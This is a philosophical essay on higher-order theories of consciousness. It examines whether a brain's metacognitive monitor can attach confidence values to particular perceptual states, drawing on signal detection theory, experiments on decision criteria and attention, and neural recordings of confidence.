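One explanation is that experience is much sparser than it seems. Change blindness suggests this, as does George Sperling's finding that people who briefly see an array of letters can report only three to five of them after a second. On this view, you seem to see the whole room because any part of it becomes conscious as soon as you check. Graziano and Sigman's results offer modest support. When the red circle came early, people were often right about a letter or its close neighbours but had little confidence, which Graziano and Sigman compare to blindsight. The comparison is tentative because, as they point out, someone who is sure of a letter but doubts its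 position would also give low ratings.

Sperling's work also supplies the main argument on the other side. If a cue comes soon after the array disappears, people do much better on the part it picks out, so information about far more than four letters must survive for a moment. On the rich account of experience, people consciously saw all the letters and forgot most of them before they could report them, while on the sparse account, the extra information was unconscious until the cue drew attention to it. The scores fit both accounts. But if the rich account is right, a serial monitor looks too slow. If each assessment takes 200 milliseconds, which is within the range of the attentional blink, twelve letters would take 2.4 seconds. In Graziano and Sigman's experiment, the benefit of an early cue shrank by nearly two thirds in about 0.4 seconds for one person and in less than 0.2 for the other.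 However, the blink may reflect the time it takes to store a letter in memory, and a monitor could be faster.

A defender could also let the tags last longer than the attention that produced them. The monitor would assess the dot and broadcast 0.95, which would tag the dot's representation, and then assess the line and broadcast 0.55. Each representation would then have its own value, and both could be conscious at once if they passed the criterion. This is probably the best version of the reply, and it combines a single broadcast number with local storage, much like the learning rule. But the system as a whole would then have one value for each state, and the single number would only be the means of delivering those values. The tags could also go out of date, like the labels on pointers. If the monitor spent 200 milliseconds on each of four objects, some tags would be most of a second old.

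Motion-induced blindness is harder to explain for any version on which attention attaches the value to a state. A viewer who has to report when the yellow disc disappears presumably attends to it and not to the crosses. Michel's suggestion that the monitor discards the disc's signal does not explain why the crosses stay conscious, unless they keep the values they received earlier or the monitor is assessing them at the same time.

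## Whether people judge simultaneous things by separate standards

A monitor that assesses the disc and the crosses at the same time must compare each internal signal with a criterion, the level the signal must exceed for the observer to report that something is there. According to one influential line of research, people use a single criterion for everything in view. Higher-order theorists have used this claim to explain why people sometimes seem to see more than their visual signals support, but later work has cast doubt on the claim.

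### Signal, noise and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people can detect something from how willing they are to report it. Suppose an observer has to say whether a faint line is on the screen. In the theory, each glimpse produces one internal number. Neurons are noisy, so the number varies even when the screen is empty, scattering around zero with a standard deviation of σ. When the line is there, the number scatters by the same amount around a higher value, μ. The observer reports a line whenever the number exceeds the absolute criterion, *k*. Reporting a line that is there is a hit, and reporting one that isn't is a false alarm. Two quantities summarise the observer's behaviour:

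d′ = μ/σ

c = k/σ − d′/2

The first, pronounced "d-prime", is the observer's sensitivity, or how far apart the two averages are in units of noise. The second, *c*, is the relative criterion, or how far *k* lies above the midpoint between the two averages in the same units. If the line appears on half of the trials, the observer gets the most answers right when *c* is zero. A positive *c* means the observer is cautious about saying yes.

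Researchers have to infer these quantities from hits and false alarms. Suppose μ is 1.5, σ is 1 and *k* is 1.2. The observer then reports 62 per cent of the lines and has false alarms on 12 per cent of the empty screens. The false-alarm rate implies that *k* is 1.2 units of noise above zero, and the hit rate implies that it is 0.3 units below the average for a line. Adding the two distances gives a d′ of 1.5, and *c* is 1.2 − 0.75, or 0.45. But doubling μ, σ and *k* would leave both rates unchanged. Researchers can therefore estimate μ/σ and *k*/σ from behaviour in this task, but not *k* itself, and this limit causes most of the problems discussed below.

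### One criterion for a strong and a weak target

Suppose the dot and the line each appear on half of the trials, with an average signal of 3 for the dot and 1 for the line, and noise of 1 for both. An observer with separate criteria would do best by setting them at 1.5 for the dot and 0.5 for the line. An observer with only one criterion might set it at 1.

| Item and criterion | Hits | False alarms |
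|---|---|---|
| Dot, own criterion of 1.5 | 93% | 7% |
| Line, own criterion of 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Dot, shared criterion of 1 | 98% | 16% |
| Line, shared criterion of 1 | 50% | 16% |

With a shared criterion, the observer misses the line more often because the dot's strong signal raises the criterion for both. False alarms also change, and are especially informative because they occur when there is no target, so only the noise and the criterion affect them.

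In *Failure to handle more than one internal representation in visual detection tasks*, Gorea and Sagi (2000) asked people to detect a target near the limit of visibility, either alone or together with a target of a different contrast. The rate of false alarms differed between the two situations. Gorea and Sagi concluded that when several stimuli appear, people can't keep a separate record of how each signal varies or a separate criterion for each stimulus, so they use one criterion for all. A second study, in 2001, found a similar effect when people had to detect an increase in contrast.

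Other researchers extended the idea from things seen together to things seen at different times. Lee, Denison and Ma (2023), in *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making*, describe a proposal by Ko and Lau that the criterion in blindsight never adjusts to the weaker signals left after brain damage. Suppose the damage reduces the average signal from 3 to 1 while the criterion stays at 1.5. The patient will then report only 31 per cent of the targets, even though the signal is still strong enough for them to guess well above chance.

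### Seeing more where attention is elsewhere

Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues (2011), in *Attention induces conservative subjective biases in visual perception*, found that attention, which usually helps people see, can also make them less likely to say they saw something. Each quadrant of the screen had a patch of visual noise that might contain faint stripes. A cue directed people to attend to two diagonally opposite quadrants. People then said whether there had been stripes at either the cued or the uncued locations. The researchers gave the uncued stripes more contrast, so that d′ was about the same for both.

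With sensitivity matched, people reported seeing stripes more often in the unattended patches, whether or not stripes were there. In another version, people judged which way the stripes tilted and rated how visible they were. They rated the unattended stripes as more visible, although they were no better at judging their tilt. The detection bias persisted when people received payoffs and feedback after every trial, and eye movements did not explain it.

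Rahnev and colleagues' explanation combines Gorea and Sagi's single criterion with the assumption that signals vary more without attention. If the criterion stays in the same place, a more variable signal crosses it more often.

Lau and Brown used this to argue for higher-order theory. People reported more experience for a signal that was no better, so something besides the quality of the first-order representation must affect what they experience. In the model, this is the criterion. They argue that setting the criterion is a higher-order process because it requires representing how strong the signals usually are when nothing is there and how much they vary. These are properties of first-order representations rather than of objects in the world. Lau and Brown treat it as established that people use one criterion for attended and unattended things seen together.

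A critic could say that people merely answered yes more readily for the unattended patches, without seeing them more vividly. Lau and Brown reply that a rise in both yes answers and visibility ratings is the best evidence about experience we can get, and that the bias looks automatic because feedback did not remove it. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that people followed a deliberate strategy. But the two measures are less independent than Lau and Brown suggest, since in the model both come from comparing a signal with a criterion, and a badly placed criterion could distort both.

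### Why the same data fit a criterion that moves

In 2002 Kontsevich and others objected to Gorea and Sagi's inference. According to Lee and colleagues, they argued that nobody could know how noisy the internal signals were at each contrast, and that the noise may not have been constant. Suppose an observer has a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent for each of two targets, which puts *k* at one standard deviation of the noise, σ. If σ is 1 for both targets, *k* is 1 for both and the observer has one criterion. If σ is 1 for one target and 1.5 for the other, *k* is 1 and 1.5, and the observer has two criteria that happen to produce the same false-alarm rate.

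Lee and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the experiment on attention. Suppose d′ is 1.5 for both patches, and σ is 1 for the attended patch and 1.5 for the unattended one. The unattended patch's average signal must then be 2.25, because 2.25/1.5 = 1.5. Rahnev and colleagues found that *c* was lower for unattended patches, and the table shows which criteria would produce this result.

| Patch | σ | k | c | Hits | False alarms |
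|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended | 1 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 62% | 12% |
| Unattended, same criterion | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 76% | 21% |
| Unattended, criterion raised somewhat | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 69% | 16% |
| Unattended, criterion raised in proportion to the noise | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 62% | 12% |

Keeping *k* at 1.2 lowers *c* from 0.45 to 0.05, as the single-criterion model predicts. Raising *k* to 1.5 also lowers *c*, to 0.25. Any criterion below 1.8 for the unattended patch fits the finding. Lee and colleagues give the example of an observer whose criterion rises with the square root of the noise, which would be about 1.47 here. The result does rule out an observer who adjusts fully, and Lee and colleagues agree with Rahnev and colleagues that people don't adjust fully.

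Knowing *c* exactly wouldn't settle the matter either. If *c* is 0.05 and d′ is 1.5 for the unattended patch, then *k* is 0.8 times σ, but σ is still unknown. If σ is 1.5, the criterion is still 1.2. If σ is 2, the criterion has gone up to 1.6. If attention doesn't affect the noise, σ is 1 and the criterion has gone down to 0.8.

People may set two criteria separately even when the criteria are equal. Lee and colleagues show that an observer who sets each criterion by the rules of probability, but has wrong beliefs about their own sensitivity, could produce the same pattern. Suppose the observer thinks d′ is 2.4 with attention and 1.6 without it, when it is really 1.5 in both cases. Given these beliefs, the best criterion is half the believed d′ times σ. If σ is 1 for the attended patch and 1.5 for the unattended one, the two separately calculated criteria are 1.2 × 1 and 0.8 × 1.5, which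 both equal 1.2.

### Tasks that can locate the criterion

Lee and colleagues argue that an experiment can find *k* only if the internal signal corresponds to something the researchers can measure, such as an angle in degrees, and people have a reason to move their criterion when the signal gets noisier. The second requirement excludes many ordinary tasks, such as judging only whether a line tilts left or right, because vertical is the best dividing point however blurred the line is.

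A 2018 study led by Rachel Denison used a task that meets both requirements. People saw a tilted pattern and judged which of two categories it came from. Both categories were centred on horizontal, but one had a narrow range of tilts and the other a broad range. A pattern close to horizontal probably came from the narrow category and a steeply tilted one from the broad category, so the best strategy is to set a cut-off angle on each side of horizontal.

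The best cut-off depends on the noise in the observer's measurement of the tilt. For example, if the tilts in the two categories have standard deviations of 3 and 12 degrees, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the best cut-off is about 5.9 degrees. If inattention raises the noise to 4 degrees, the best cut-off rises to about 7.4, because a tilt that looks like 6 or 7 degrees could now easily be a smaller one that the observer has misjudged. According to Lee and colleagues, people's cut-offs moved with attention and were close to the best ones.

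Other studies found that criteria move, but not far enough. Researchers can work out where an observer's criterion is by adding so much visible variation to the stimuli that the noise in the observer's own brain hardly matters. Zak and others (2012) and Rahnev (2021) did this and found that the criteria for two conditions differ but are closer together than they should be, which they called criterion attraction. In the illustration, an observer might use cut-offs of 6.3 and 7 degrees. People in the 2012 study varied, and those who knew how the experiment worked came closer to the best criteria. Attraction seems the best reading of the evidence so far, since it also explains why people in the attention experiment fell short.

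How strongly two criteria affect each other may depend on how alike the things being judged are. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, had people alternate between two search tasks. The target was present on 10, 50 or 90 per cent of trials in the first task and always on half in the second. Changing how common the target was in the first search affected performance in the second only when the two used identical items. Further tests suggested that the main factor was how similar the items looked. This is a conference abstract, and people did one search at a time, so it concerns standards that people keep over a session. If the result also holds for things seen together, two red dots would be more likely to share a criterion than a dot and a line.

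None of this directly tests the criterion that matters most to theories of consciousness, which is the one for seeing anything at all. In the categorisation tasks, people could see the pattern and had to decide what kind it was, whereas Rahnev and colleagues asked whether anything was there. Lee and colleagues call for a detection task that meets their two requirements. Until someone runs one, a fixed criterion for detection remains possible, though the case for it is much weaker than Lau and Brown assumed.

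A flexible criterion might help Lau and Brown's broader argument, because it would strengthen their claim that setting the criterion is a higher-order process. An observer who moves the criterion needs to estimate how noisy the signal from each patch is, and that estimate is about a first-order representation. A fixed criterion needs no such estimate, since it could simply be built into how the neurons are connected. But without a fixed criterion, Lau and Brown would lose their simple explanation of why unattended things look clearer. The monitor would also have to match each noise estimate to its signal.

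### A shared criterion and a shared tag

Even if Gorea and Sagi's conclusion is right, it does not show that the monitor has a single output for everything it assesses. One criterion can produce separate verdicts, just as an exam with one pass mark gives each student a separate result. If the criterion is 1.2, the dot's signal is 2.0 and the line's is 0.8, the monitor can classify the dot as present and the line as absent. Each verdict can then become a tag on a different representation.

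A system can also have separate criteria but a single output. A building might have a sensitive smoke detector in the bedroom and a less sensitive one in the kitchen, both connected to the same siren, which doesn't show where the smoke is. So evidence that criteria are flexible does not by itself establish what a tag is about.

Rahnev and colleagues' experiment requires separate verdicts for different patches. People gave different answers about attended and unattended patches, and the single-criterion model explains the difference by comparing each patch's signal with the criterion separately. The experiment doesn't show when people reached these verdicts. Because the question about a particular location came after the display, the monitor could have assessed all the patches at once or only the relevant patch once the question was asked.

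The shared criterion still matters because it lets one item affect the judgment of another. In the dot-and-line example, the dot's presence made the observer miss the line more often. A theory in which the criterion determines what is conscious would then imply that a clear dot can keep a faint line from being consciously experienced, even though the monitor never confuses the two.

### Confident errors in crowded displays

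One experiment comes close to a real case of one output for many items. In *Visual Clutter Causes High-Magnitude Errors*, Baldassi, Megna and Burr (2006) showed people a ring of striped patches around the centre of gaze for a tenth of a second. All the patches were vertical except one, the target, which could be anywhere in the ring. People reported which way the target tilted, along with either how much it tilted or how confident they were.

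The surprising results come from trials on which people got the direction wrong. They reported only a slight tilt when the target was alone, but a tilt about four times as large when it was among 15 vertical patches. They were also more confident in their errors with 16 patches, giving the lowest confidence rating on only 30 per cent of errors, compared with 60 per cent for a lone target. Only four people gave confidence ratings, but the reported tilts showed the same pattern in more detail.

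Baldassi and colleagues explain this with a model in which the brain measures the tilt of every patch with some noise and bases the answer on whichever measurement is furthest from vertical. Noise makes any one vertical patch look tilted by more than two standard deviations about 5 per cent of the time. With 15 vertical patches, at least one looks that tilted about 50 per cent of the time. If that patch seems to tilt the wrong way, the observer gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

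The data are also evidence against a monitor that averages. People's reports clustered around two values, a strong tilt in the correct direction and a strong one in the wrong direction. An average of many independent measurements would produce a single cluster, so the largest measurements must get extra weight. Taking the maximum would do this, but Baldassi and colleagues note that squaring the measurements before adding them would work too, and then every patch would contribute to the answer.

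If the monitor uses the maximum, many of these confident errors involve a value attached to the wrong item. In those cases, the confidence came from a vertical patch that noise had made look tilted, but the observer took it to be about the target. On a causal account, it was about the vertical patch's representation. However, nobody asked the observers where the target was. They might have pointed to the misleading patch, in which case the value would have stayed attached to the representation that produced it, and the error would be about which patch was the target.

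Attention could prevent the effect. In a control experiment with two people, every display had 16 patches, but sometimes a circle marked the target's position just beforehand. When it did, the two clusters disappeared, as if the target had been alone. This means the effect depends on how many items people had to consider, rather than how many were on the screen.

### Rating one thing among several

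In that task, people gave one answer for the whole display. Palmer, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial selectivity in visual detection suffers when attention is divided*, asked for a separate answer about each of two squares of flickering noise, one on each side of the screen's centre. Each square might briefly contain faint horizontal stripes. Afterwards, people rated the squares one at a time, in an unpredictable order, as "likely no", "guess no", "guess yes" or "likely yes". In other blocks, only one side mattered. Six people each completed 640 trials in every main condition.

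People did only 1.4 percentage points worse when rating both squares than when rating one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is hard to explain if they had a single value for the pair. On trials when only one square contained stripes, they would then have given both squares the same rating and performed at chance.

The ratings were still not fully separate. People did better when both squares had stripes or neither did than when only one had them. The gap was 6.3 points when they had to rate both squares and 2.3 when one side was irrelevant. Palmer and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bonnel and others, in which people reported whether each of two small lights had brightened. When both lights mattered, people were right 82 per cent of the time if the lights did the same thing and 67 per cent if they did not. When only one light mattered, there was almost no difference.

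According to Palmer and colleagues, the second square changed how well people could tell stripes from noise, not just how readily they said yes, so a shared criterion would not fully explain the effect. Their second experiment suggests that the signals from the two squares mix in memory or in the decision, after perception. In a simple model, each rating depends mostly on its own square and slightly on the other. If the weights were 0.9 and 0.1, and the signals were 1.5 for the striped square and 0 for the empty one, the ratings would reflect values of 1.35 and 0.15. Each rating would be mainly about its own square, but not about that square alone.

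Something similar holds for items in working memory. Sahar, Sidi and Makovski (2020), in *A Metacognitive Perspective of Visual Working Memory With Rich Complex Objects*, showed 22 people six pictures of everyday objects, one after another, each in a different place. One of the pictures then reappeared, and people clicked on where it had been and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They were right on 44 per cent of trials, while guessing would give 17 per cent. Accuracy and confidence were both highest for the last picture. Confidence matched accuracy well for the last two pictures but was too high for the first four. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.52, on a scale where 1 means that higher confidence always goes with the right answer.

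So people holding six pictures in mind can give a rating that suits the one they are asked about. If they had one value for the whole set, the rating would not depend on which picture they were asked about. But the correlation pools pictures from all six positions, so some of it may come from people knowing that recent things are easier to remember, without any access to how good a particular memory is. People also gave the rating after the question, so they may have had six values beforehand or worked out a single value when asked.

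A rating of a whole display can miss differences in how accurately people judge its items. In *Visibility Is Not Performance*, Persuh and Mulvey (2026) showed people two or three items that differed in colour, orientation or shape, and asked them whether any item appeared twice and how visible the display was. Accuracy fell when there were more items or harder features, but visibility ratings stayed about the same. With the larger displays, accuracy was lowest for orientation, yet people rated those displays as more visible than the ones with shapes. Persuh and Mulvey take this as support for the view that experience is richer than what people can report.

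The published abstract gives no figures, and another explanation is possible. People have to compare the items to spot a repeat, and they could see each one clearly but still compare them badly. The rating covered the whole display, so it can't show whether one of the items was unclear. Asking people to rate each item separately, as Palmer and colleagues did with their two squares, would help to tell these possibilities apart.

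## How much structure a monitor's output needs

People can rate two squares separately, so their brains must keep more than one number's worth of information about the display until they answer. A monitor could supply this in several ways. A tag might vary along more than one dimension, such as how strong a signal is and whether it comes from outside the brain. The output might have a fixed slot for each target, with one number for the dot and another for the line. Or it might include confidence in a relation between two states, for example that the dot is brighter than the line. Each of these outputs is a list of numbers and so could be called multidimensional, but they differ in whether they show what each number is about.

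### How many dimensions the theories need

Peters and Azimi Asrari compare higher-order theories by the number of dimensions in the higher-order state. They count one in HOSS, the strength of the first-order signal. PRM has two, because it adds whether the signal comes from the world or from the brain itself. Brown's HOROR theory has more, because it adds the content of the first-order representation. Content itself has several dimensions, since describing a colour usually takes three numbers, for hue, saturation and brightness, and the dot also has a shape, a size and a position.

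This count reasonably leaves out Michel's pointer, since an address isn't a property that one state can have to a higher degree than another. But PRM has two dimensions with or without pointers, so the number of dimensions doesn't show whether a theory can determine which state a confidence value is about.

Fleming suggests that the awareness state in HOSS may need a second dimension. He imagines someone in a dark room who is told, once with their eyes open and once with them closed, that there may have been a faint flash. Even if activity in the early visual areas is identical both times, the person can be sure of not having seen a flash when their eyes were closed. The two cases differ in expected precision, which is how little noise the person expects in a signal. The awareness state would then encode whether something could be seen as well as whether something is seen.

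In *Distinguishing absence of awareness from awareness of absence*, Mazor and Fleming (2020) explain that a single scale from absent to present treats two different states alike. Someone who reports not seeing a target may have been clearly aware that it wasn't there, or may have been barely aware of anything because their attention had lapsed. Being aware of an absence depends on believing that one would have noticed the thing had it been there, which is a belief about one's own mind.

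This is a good reason for a second dimension, but it doesn't help with the dot and the line. If the person's eyes are open, expected precision is high for both. Mazor and Fleming allow expected precision to vary with place and sense. At a concert, a person might expect precise signals from hearing and poor ones from vision. Someone looking at the centre of a screen might expect precise signals there and poor ones at the edge. The monitor then has a slot for each sense or place, but the value in each slot is still independent of what the person sees or hears there.

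### Whether more dimensions settle the target

A second number doesn't help if the monitor computes it from all the states together. Suppose the monitor outputs the mean and the product of the reliabilities of the dot and the line, which are 0.75 and 0.5225. The two reliabilities are then the solutions of x² − 1.5x + 0.5225 = 0, which are 0.95 and 0.55, but you can't tell from these numbers which one belongs to the dot.

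| Output | Dot 0.95, line 0.55 | Dot 0.55, line 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and product | (0.75, 0.5225) | (0.75, 0.5225) |
| Maximum and minimum | (0.95, 0.55) | (0.95, 0.55) |
| One slot for the dot, one for the line | (0.95, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.95) |

In the first scene, the last two monitors output the same numbers. They differ only when the dot and the line swap reliabilities, because each position in the slotted list belongs to a particular state, while each position in the other list belongs to a rank. Like a single number, a list whose positions are not tied to states doesn't specify which state each value is about.

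One could object that a tag with enough dimensions would usually fit only one state. Suppose eight states are active, and the monitor tags one of them on dimensions that each have ten equally likely levels and vary independently. The chance that at least two of the eight states would get the same tag is 98 per cent with one dimension, 25 per cent with two, and about 0.3 per cent with four.

This reply is a version of the description account, and it works only if the rest of the system can measure the same properties of every active state and look for a match. A system that could do this would already have measures of each state's strength and reliability, so a monitor would add little. The states that a monitor most needs to distinguish are also the least likely to differ by chance. Two identical red dots, for example, may match on every dimension except position.

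Recording position in the tag would distinguish the two dots, just as adding a location to a description does, and recording colour or shape would distinguish the dot from the line. So extra dimensions can determine which state the tag is about, provided at least one of them depends on which state that is. HOROR has such a dimension because its higher-order state includes content. HOSS and PRM without pointers don't, because their dimensions are properties that any state could have.

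### Slots and what the monitor expects

A slot determines which target a value is about without describing that target, because the rest of the system treats the first number as being about the dot and the second as being about the line. This needs little structure when the targets stay the same from moment to moment, as when each slot is assigned to a region of the visual field. It is less suitable for objects, which come and go. A pointer needs no fixed slot because the target's address is sent with the value.

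Some evidence suggests that the monitor treats different parts of the visual field differently. Peters and Azimi Asrari propose that the brain estimates its own uncertainty much as it estimates things in the world, by combining a momentary estimate with what it has learned to expect:

p(uncertainty | estimate) ∝ p(estimate | uncertainty) × p(uncertainty)

The last term is the expectation. They cite an earlier study by Winter and Peters, who found that simple errors in what people expect of central and peripheral vision could explain why their reports of how well they see sometimes differ from how well they perform.

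If a monitor's expectations about noise vary with place, it has to match each estimate with the expectation for the right place. Suppose it expects noise of 1 at the centre of the visual field and 3 at the edge, its momentary estimate for a line at the edge is 2, and it weights the estimate and the expectation equally. Its combined estimate should be 2.5. If it uses the expectation for the centre, it gets 1.5 and becomes too confident about the line. So the monitor must keep track of which state it is assessing even before it outputs anything.

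### Confidence in a relation

A confidence value for every item can still leave out something that matters. Suppose the observer estimates the brightness of the dot and of the line, and the error in each estimate has a variance of 1. How sure the observer should be that the dot is the brighter of the two depends on whether the errors go together. If ρ is the correlation between them, then

variance of the difference = 1 + 1 − 2ρ

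The difference between the two estimates has a variance of 2 if their errors are uncorrelated, but only 0.2 if the correlation is 0.9, because an error that raises both estimates cancels when the observer subtracts one from the other. A momentary change in attention that makes everything look slightly brighter would cause such an error. The values in the table hold if the dot looks brighter by 1 unit, the errors are normally distributed, and the observer has no prior reason to think either item is brighter.

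| Correlation between errors | Variance of the difference | Chance that the dot really is brighter | Variance of the average brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 76% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 99% | 0.95 |
| −0.9 | 3.8 | 70% | 0.05 |

A monitor that outputs one value for the dot and one for the line gives the same output in all three rows, even though one observer should be almost certain about the comparison and another should have real doubts. The correlation that helps with the comparison also makes the average brightness less certain, so no adjustment to the two separate values would be right for both questions.

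The number of tags needed for relations grows quickly, since eight items have 28 pairs and twelve have 66. Some networks that predict protein shapes output confidence scores for pairs as well as for single parts, but a brain might do better to compute the correlation only when someone asks for a comparison.

It is also debatable whether relations need a separate kind of tag. If the visual system represents "the dot is brighter than the line", that is one more first-order representation and could have its own slot. This seems right for relations that people see directly, but not for relations that the system works out later from the separate estimates, because that requires the correlation, which the separate tags don't contain. Some results in the previous sections may involve such relations. People who doubted which of two letters came first, or which position a letter had been in, may have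 had good reason to be sure of each letter.

### What brain recordings show about content

Theorists can give the monitor whatever output it needs, but whether confidence signals in the brain vary with content is an empirical question. In rats, single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, signal confidence in a choice in the same way whether the rat chose by smell or by sound. Their activity also predicts how long the rat will wait and whether it will change strategy on later trials. This is a good example of a content-invariant signal, one that stays the same whatever the accompanying representation is about.

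In people, a general signal seems to coexist with more specific ones. Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, scanned the brains of 24 people as they chose either the brighter of two words or shapes, or the one they had studied earlier. Accuracy was similar in the two tasks, at 77 and 78 per cent. People rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In control blocks they pressed whichever number the computer highlighted, so the researchers could separate confidence from button pressing.

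Morales and colleagues trained a decoder to tell high from low confidence in one task and tested it on the other. This worked in part of the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and in the precuneus, further back. In the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, the decoder was right 62 per cent of the time within a task, where guessing would give 50, but it did not transfer reliably between tasks. They suggest that this region may add information about the task to a general feeling of confidence. They note that the prefrontal cortex could equally estimate confidence for the task at hand first and then pass that estimate to the medial areas.

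A study of brain damage also suggests that some of the brain's self-monitoring is specific to one domain. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, found that patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex were worse at judging their own perception but not their own memory.

These results concern the kind of task, a much coarser distinction than the one between a dot and a line. People in the scanner also did the tasks in separate runs, so they always knew which task they were rating their confidence in. A signal specific to perception could apply equally to every perceptual judgment without indicating which item on the screen it was about.

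Recordings from single neurons show that general and specific signals can be closely mixed. In *The geometry of domain-general performance monitoring representations*, Fu, Beam and colleagues recorded from the medial frontal cortex of people doing two tasks with three types of conflict, such as when a word names one colour but appears in another. Activity patterns for conflict, errors and the need for control were similar across the tasks but also carried information about the task. According to Cosmos, a science magazine, earlier researchers had thought that the neurons signalling that something went wrong were in a different place from those signalling what went wrong, but the study found them intermingled. Most of these neurons became active only after the person had decided or acted.

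The general signal doesn't always appear. The review *Cognitive Control* describes recordings from inside the skull during three other conflict tasks, where conflict signals did not transfer from one task to another. It also explains why both kinds of signal could be useful. A general signal is enough to raise attention or effort, but a specific one can show which of many adjustments to make. This is close to the difference between knowing that something in view is unreliable and knowing that the line is unreliable. However, conflict and error signals are not confidence values, so these studies are better evidence of what the medial frontal cortex can represent than of what a perceptual monitor outputs.

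Barnett, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness*, studied something closer to the tag in higher-order theories. They reanalysed magnetic recordings from 17 people who saw a square or a diamond for a thirtieth of a second and rated their experience as none, a weak glimpse, almost clear or clear. Each rating had a similar pattern of activity for squares and diamonds, and neighbouring ratings had more similar patterns than distant ones. Both results would be expected if a single scale of vividness applied to any shape.

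To find out where in the brain this happens, Barnett and colleagues also reanalysed scans of 29 people who briefly saw a rooster, a fish, a watering can or a football. In visual, parietal and frontal areas, a decoder trained to tell clear from unclear sightings of animals also worked on objects, and one trained on objects worked on animals. They found no evidence of vividness signals specific to one kind of content. They could use activity in a visual region, but not a frontal one, to decode whether the picture showed an animal.

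The null results deserve some caution. Even in the visual region, the decoder identified the content only 52 per cent of the time, and only on trials that people rated as clearer, so it might easily miss weak content signals in frontal areas. Barnett and colleagues also point out that a scanner averages over many neurons, so neurons specific to different contents could look like one general signal if they are close together. Each trial had only one target, so the signal could have been general without being ambiguous.

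Seeing and imagining may share a scale of vividness. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* reports that the same frontal regions and part of the insula track how vivid an imagined picture is and how visible a real one is. A decoder trained on one also worked on the other, though it was right only 52 to 53 per cent of the time. If the monitor used only this scale, a vividly imagined dot could score higher than a faint real line.

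Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022), in *Perceptual reality monitoring*, argue that signal strength alone can't reliably separate perception from imagination. Some people have extremely vivid mental images and still know that they are imagining. In the Perky effect, people fail to notice a faint real object while they are imagining the same thing. They propose that higher-level circuits also weigh how precise a signal is and how much control the person has over it. This supports PRM's second dimension, but when a person is seeing one thing and imagining another, a verdict of "imagined" still has to be linked to the right state.

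### How one population can carry both

A group of neurons can carry a general confidence signal and information about content at the same time. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each fire ten times a second at rest, and both fire faster as confidence rises. If the state is the dot, A fires slightly more and B slightly less, and if it is the line, the reverse:

A = 10 + 10c + 3s

B = 10 + 10c − 3s

Here *c* is confidence, and *s* is 1 for the dot and −1 for the line. Adding the two rates gives 20 + 20c, which depends only on confidence. Subtracting B from A gives 6s, which depends only on which item it is. Confidence and identity therefore lie along different directions in the space of possible firing rates. A decoder trained to read confidence from the dot would also work on the line, so successful transfer doesn't show that a population lacks information about content. A scanner that measured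 only the sum couldn't distinguish the dot from the line.

This code works when the monitor assesses one item at a time. Now suppose it assesses two, and each adds its contribution to the resting rate. The table compares this shared code with one in which each neuron is a slot, so that A responds only to confidence in the dot and B only to confidence in the line.

| Items assessed | Shared code (A, B) | Slot code (A, B) |
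|---|---|---|
| Dot alone, 0.95 | 22.5, 16.5 | 19.5, 10 |
| Line alone, 0.95 | 16.5, 22.5 | 10, 19.5 |
| Dot 0.95 and line 0.55 | 25, 25 | 19.5, 15.5 |
| Dot 0.55 and line 0.95 | 25, 25 | 15.5, 19.5 |

When both items are present, the identity signals in the shared code cancel, so the rates are the same whichever item is the reliable one. In the slot code, the rates differ between the two cases. For single items, though, a decoder of the total rate transfers between dot and line in both codes, so experiments that show one item at a time and test only for transfer can't show which code the brain uses. Showing two items of different reliability and then swapping the reliabilities would test this directly.

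### Whether uncertainty in the same neurons is higher-order

The simplest way to link a degree of certainty to a content is for the same neurons to carry both. Theories of probabilistic population codes propose that sensory areas do this. Suppose each neuron in a group responds most to a particular tilt and less to tilts further from it. When a line appears, the neurons that prefer its tilt fire most, so activity across the group forms a hill. The position of the hill gives the tilt, and its height gives the certainty.

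In a simple version, the neurons' preferred tilts are evenly spread, their responses have the same bell shape, and their spikes vary independently in the way known as a Poisson process. Then

variance of the estimated tilt = w² / n

where *w* is the width of each neuron's response curve and *n* is the total number of spikes. If *w* is 20 degrees, 100 spikes give an estimate with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and 25 spikes give one of 4 degrees. The uncertainty can't attach to the wrong tilt, because the spikes that carry it are the ones that represent the tilt.

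Something similar may happen when an animal makes a choice. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes recordings from the parietal cortex of monkeys that judged which way dots were moving and answered by looking at one of two targets. Neurons linked to the chosen target fired faster as evidence for it built up, while those linked to the other target were relatively quiet. To study confidence, the researchers sometimes let the monkeys take a smaller but certain reward instead of answering. If this firing also expresses confidence, it is clear which choice the confidence is about, because each neuron is linked to a fixed place on the screen.

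But it is doubtful that this kind of uncertainty is higher-order. Peters and Azimi Asrari discuss two methods, PRINCE and TAFKAP, which use brain scans to estimate the uncertainty in the visual cortex's representation of a tilt. When the estimated uncertainty was higher, people's answers varied more and were more biased. The researchers who developed the methods concluded that people monitor their own uncertainty and use it. Peters and Azimi Asrari reply that the results show only that uncertainty in the first-order representation affects decisions. Showing that people monitor their uncertainty would require measuring their own estimate of it separately from the uncertainty itself.

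I think they are right. A hill of 25 spikes amounts to something like "the line is tilted by 10 degrees, give or take 4", which is a vague claim about the line. Similarly, a blurred photograph is imprecise, but it isn't a picture of its own blur. The strongest objection is that a population code can be wrong about its own reliability. Injected noise, as in the experiment Michel cites, could cause this, because extra spikes would narrow the estimate even if they carried no information. But an estimate that is too narrow can simply be an overconfident claim about the line, which doesn't require a second state that represents the first.

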